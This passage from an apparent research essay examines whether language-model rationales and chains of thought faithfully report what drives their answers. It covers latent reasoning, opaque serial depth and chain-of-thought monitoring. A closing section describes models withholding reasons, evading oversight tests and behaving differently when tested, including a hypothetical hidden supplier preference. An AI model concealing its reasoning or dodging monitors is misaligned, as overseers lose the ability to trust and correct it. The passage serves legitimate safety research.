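The researchers tested for grounding by adding small sets of new parameters to the early and late versions of the large model and training each set on a single new character. They estimated how much each part of the additions contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts contributed in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Models with accurate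 reports needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as those with inaccurate reports to recover the same share of their performance.

This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, and researchers can collect it without understanding what the report means. However, every accurate reporter was built on the late version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so some of the difference could be an effect of longer training unrelated to reporting. The method also distinguishes groups better than individuals, because the accurate reporters varied widely and some scored no higher than the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but they don't treat low similarity as strong evidence that the reports are inaccurate. An accurate reporter with a low score might be a correct confabulator,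 or the measure might have missed the connection.

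## What the evidence on experts predicts for highly capable AI

The research on experts suggests that a language model's rationales could become less informative as the model becomes more capable. The argument has four premises:

1. People report most accurately the steps they were attending to, and least accurately what they did by recognition or automatic skill.
2. Practice moves work out of attention and into recognition and automatic skill.
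3. More capable models do more of their work within a forward pass, where they write nothing down.
4. Models learn to explain choices from human accounts, which already omit causes, and training rewards them for text that people find convincing.

If all four are true, a highly capable model's rationales would stay fluent while naming fewer of the factors that determined its answers.

### The premises about people

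Ericsson and Simon's evidence supports the premise about attention well, at least for what people say during a task. But people can sometimes say true things about work they never put into words. People who chose between homes reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each factor, and Plunkett and colleagues' models reported such weights even though they appeared nowhere in the conversation. So work that leaves no written trace is harder to report, but not always impossible.

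The premise that practice reduces what experts can report is well supported for routine actions, such as an experienced golfer's putt, but much less so for judgement. Experience made almost no difference to how well Dhami's magistrates knew which cues they used. Automatic skills also free attention for harder problems, as Feldon argues. Practice may therefore reduce what a surgeon can report about suturing but leave her plenty to report about her hardest operations. The same could be true of models, since people give more capable models harder problems.

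### How much models can do without writing

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions that combined several facts and made them answer immediately. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing the number down. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

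| Model | Questions combining two facts | Questions combining three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on questions that combined four facts. Progress has also been uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the earlier Opus 4. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

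The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with irrelevant filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. Some newer models evidently benefit from extra computation that did not help the earlier model.

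The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the model appears to write out less of its reasoning, and Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also improve this ability. They expect models' chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect.

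A model can do only so much before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, depth, is the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, between one readable piece of text and the next. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. They calculate that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 4,490, and the version with 27 billion at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

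Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, models have improved mainly by making better use of the depth they have. Depth could rise sharply if developers adopt designs that pass internal results directly from one forward pass to the next, which could let a model reason at length without writing any of it down.

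Depth matters less for recognition, which needs few steps in sequence. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models scored 68% to 95% on tests of knowledge and science when they could write only 32 tokens (small pieces of text). Diagnosing a familiar illness is probably more like answering these questions than doing a long calculation.

Long sequences of steps are different. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on a simple puzzle. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to work out where they end up after between 2 and 24 swaps. When the models had to answer immediately, the share of two-swap puzzles they solved rose with size, from 9% to 58% in one family. With four or more swaps, even the largest models did no better than chance.

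A little arithmetic shows what this implies for the written record. Suppose a task has *k* steps that must happen in order, and a model can do *s* of them in one forward pass. It then has to write at least this many intermediate results:

⌈*k* / *s*⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For 24 swaps, a model that can do one swap per pass must write at least 23 results, a model that can do two must write 11, and a model that can do eight must write only 2. Models often write more than the minimum. But if a developer doubles the number of swaps a model can do per pass and users give it problems twice as long, it can write as many results as before, with each covering twice as much hidden work. A long chain of thought on a hard problem could therefore record a smaller share of the work than a shorter one from an older model.

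### Imitation and reward

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see training on human text as a reason to expect readable reasoning, because a model that learns to predict what people write should use words much as people do. But a readable account can describe the wrong process, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1. People rarely cite an item's position on a table or a house's asking price when they explain a choice, so a model that imitates their explanations will rarely mention such influences either.

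The effect of reward is less clear. Lanham and colleagues suggested that training a model to produce text people rate highly might make its answers depend less on its own reasoning. Xin tested for this dependence by replacing one correct state in a model's written steps with a wrong one and letting the model continue. In versions of Qwen3 with at least 4 billion parameters, training after the initial stage changed the rate at which the error carried through to the answer by less than three percentage points. However, the steps in this puzzle were lists of box positions, which don't vary in how persuasive they are, so the test could hardly detect a preference for convincing reasons.

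Rewarding correct answers may even make written reasoning more useful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared two models that each use 10 billion parameters at a time. The written steps were necessary in 37% of cases for a MiniMax model and in none for a Qwen model. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, though the pattern did not hold for models from Google and xAI. Guo and colleagues' results also showed that training does not limit a model to the explanations it imitates.

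So the premise is right about where models get their explanations, but whether more training makes those explanations worse depends on what developers reward.

### Do larger models explain themselves better or worse?

The idea that models' explanations get worse as the models get larger comes largely from Lanham and colleagues. They compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought, assuming that reasoning which never changes the answer is unlikely to explain it. On seven of eight sets of questions, the chain of thought changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. When models added between 2 and 16 numbers, the larger ones again depended less on their written reasoning, and all the models depended on it less when the sums were easier.

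*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) questioned whether this test measures faithfulness. A weak model that favours one answer letter will often choose it with or without reasoning, so its answers will seem not to depend on its reasoning. According to Xin, small models looked much more faithful after a correction for this bias, and the corrected scores closely followed accuracy. A strong model that can reach the right answer with or without reasoning will also seem unfaithful, even if its written reasoning describes a method it uses.

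Xin's results show the opposite trend from Lanham's. After the edit, the smallest Qwen3 model carried the error through to its answer 18% of the time, and the largest did so almost every time. This was partly because small models couldn't keep track of the boxes at all. But even on puzzles where the smallest model's own steps had been correct, it followed the edit only 44% of the time. The results are compatible because Lanham's larger models often didn't need the written steps, while Xin's did. Xin's models are also far smaller than the best current ones, which may be able to do more swaps without written steps.

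Other measures show little connection with model size. Among the 12 models that Young tested with hints, size accounted for only 7% of the variation in how often they acknowledged the hint. Two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged it 56% and 81% of the time. Hase and Potts (2026) found in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that larger models were no more faithful before special training. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured simulatability, the two smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but large models weren't reliably better than medium-sized ones.

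Capability may matter more than size. Xin cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. Monitoring was easier when the deciding factor shaped the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer, which fits the difference between Xin's puzzle and Lanham's easier questions.

Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the hints in the hint test, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is good that hints no longer sway the strongest models, but the test that revealed the most omissions can no longer show whether these models leave subtler influences out of their rationales.

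The evidence so far doesn't show that explanations generally get worse as models improve. The prediction from human expertise holds best for tasks that a model used to work through in writing and can now do in one pass. Mayne and colleagues expect such tasks to become more common, and argue that researchers should therefore look for explanations that are accurate even when the model doesn't use them to produce its answer.

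### What researchers can do with a model but not with an expert

Researchers can test a model on the same film with and without the referral note as often as they like, which they can't do with a radiologist. They can also inspect and alter the model's internal activity. Neither check depends on the model's explanation of its judgment.

Rerunning a model with altered inputs can test only the factors that someone thinks to change. A medical file with ten facts, each present or absent, has 1,024 possible versions, and the cause of the model's choice may be something nobody counted as a fact, such as the order of the paragraphs. A good rationale would spare researchers much of this search by identifying which factors to test.

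Training may be the most important difference between human experts and AI, because developers can rerun a model and use the results to correct its rationales. Hase and Potts start by giving a model a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the hint. When the reasoning misleads the second model, the first model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers train on the corrected version.

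They score the second model's predictions in a way that penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Identifying 90% of influenced answers but correctly clearing only 40% of the others gives a score of 60%. Training raised the score by about 35 percentage points, and larger models gained more. The training lets the model keep deferring to professors as long as it discloses when it has done so. But the improvement did not carry over to hints that argued against an option, and accuracy rose by only two points on more varied changes to the questions.

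Another difficulty is that most explanations are easy to guess, as Li, who also worked on the Qwen and Llama experiment, points out in the essay *Introspective Interpretability*. In "Paris is the capital of", the words "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the", so a model can learn to name them without any information about its own workings. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often right for the same reason. Training therefore needs cases where the obvious explanation is wrong.

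Developers could also train a model's behaviour to fit its explanations. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this as well as training explanations to fit behaviour. If a model's explanations state that it ignores a patient's opinion about the diagnosis, the model would learn to ignore that opinion. The closest human equivalent is a clinician who follows an explicit rule and can cite it truthfully. Such training could make explanations accurate by making decisions simpler, which might reduce the model's skill if the best decisions depend on patterns that nobody can state.

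### Reasons withheld on purpose

People who confabulate believe their own explanations, so we can't learn much from research on confabulation about a model that withholds a reason because disclosing it would interfere with a goal. Some of the estate agents may have withheld reasons in this way too. In a highly capable model, withholding could be a larger danger than confabulation, because the model might explain itself accurately in tests and misleadingly elsewhere.

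Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A model with more control could more easily leave a reason out, though the finding doesn't show that it would. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor in OpenAI's tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious, but said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

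That reassurance applies more to long reasoning than to simple motives. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and its training has left it with a preference for one of them. The model may have to write out pages of cost calculations, but it needs no written steps to favour that supplier when the decision is close. Reading the calculations would not reveal the preference. Swapping the suppliers' names might, as long as the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI may also monitor models' internal activity, which could help detect reasons the model doesn't write down.

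### Learning from a program that can't explain itself

Some superhuman systems don't explain their choices. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, produces only moves and evaluations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from the program, including some that may go beyond what human players knew. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving them.

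The researchers supplied the explanation by studying AlphaZero from outside, much as Biederman and Shiffrar worked out a rule for sorting chicks. AlphaZero had no human explanations to imitate, so it couldn't present reasons copied from a chess book as its own. A highly capable system may therefore have knowledge that people can learn even if it can't describe it.

The experiment doesn't show why AlphaZero played a particular move. Like the nurses' cues, a concept can be worth teaching even if it didn't cause the choice. To test whether it did, researchers would have to alter the concept inside the program and see whether the move changed. Four players are also too few to separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice.

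### Proofs and advice

Mathematical results can be trustworthy without an explanation of how anyone found them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems, and in 2026 AI systems produced proofs that a computer can check. A checking program confirms that every line of such a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Similarly, anyone can verify that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the two factors. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need the model's rationale for that.

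A proof is pure justification. Mathematicians who have one still want understanding, but mostly of why the theorem is true and whether the method will work on other problems. A clearer proof can give them that. The theorem would still be proved without a true account of how the model found the idea, though such an account might help mathematicians find further results.

Advice rarely allows such a check. Suppose a model recommends that a city build a flood barrier instead of moving people off the flood plain. If the city builds the barrier, it will never find out how the other plan would have turned out. If the model had given similar advice many times, with prompt and clear results, its record could partly replace a check, in line with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. But few cities build enough barriers to provide such a record, so officials have to judge the model's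 reasons.

The model's reasons for recommending a barrier could all be true and the advice still be bad. A valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, but a cost the model left out can undermine the case for a barrier. Officials therefore need to know what led the model to its recommendation, including influences it didn't mention, such as an email in the files showing that the mayor already wanted a barrier. They can't rerun the city's future to test the advice, but they can remove the email, ask the model again several times, and see whether it still recommends the barrier.
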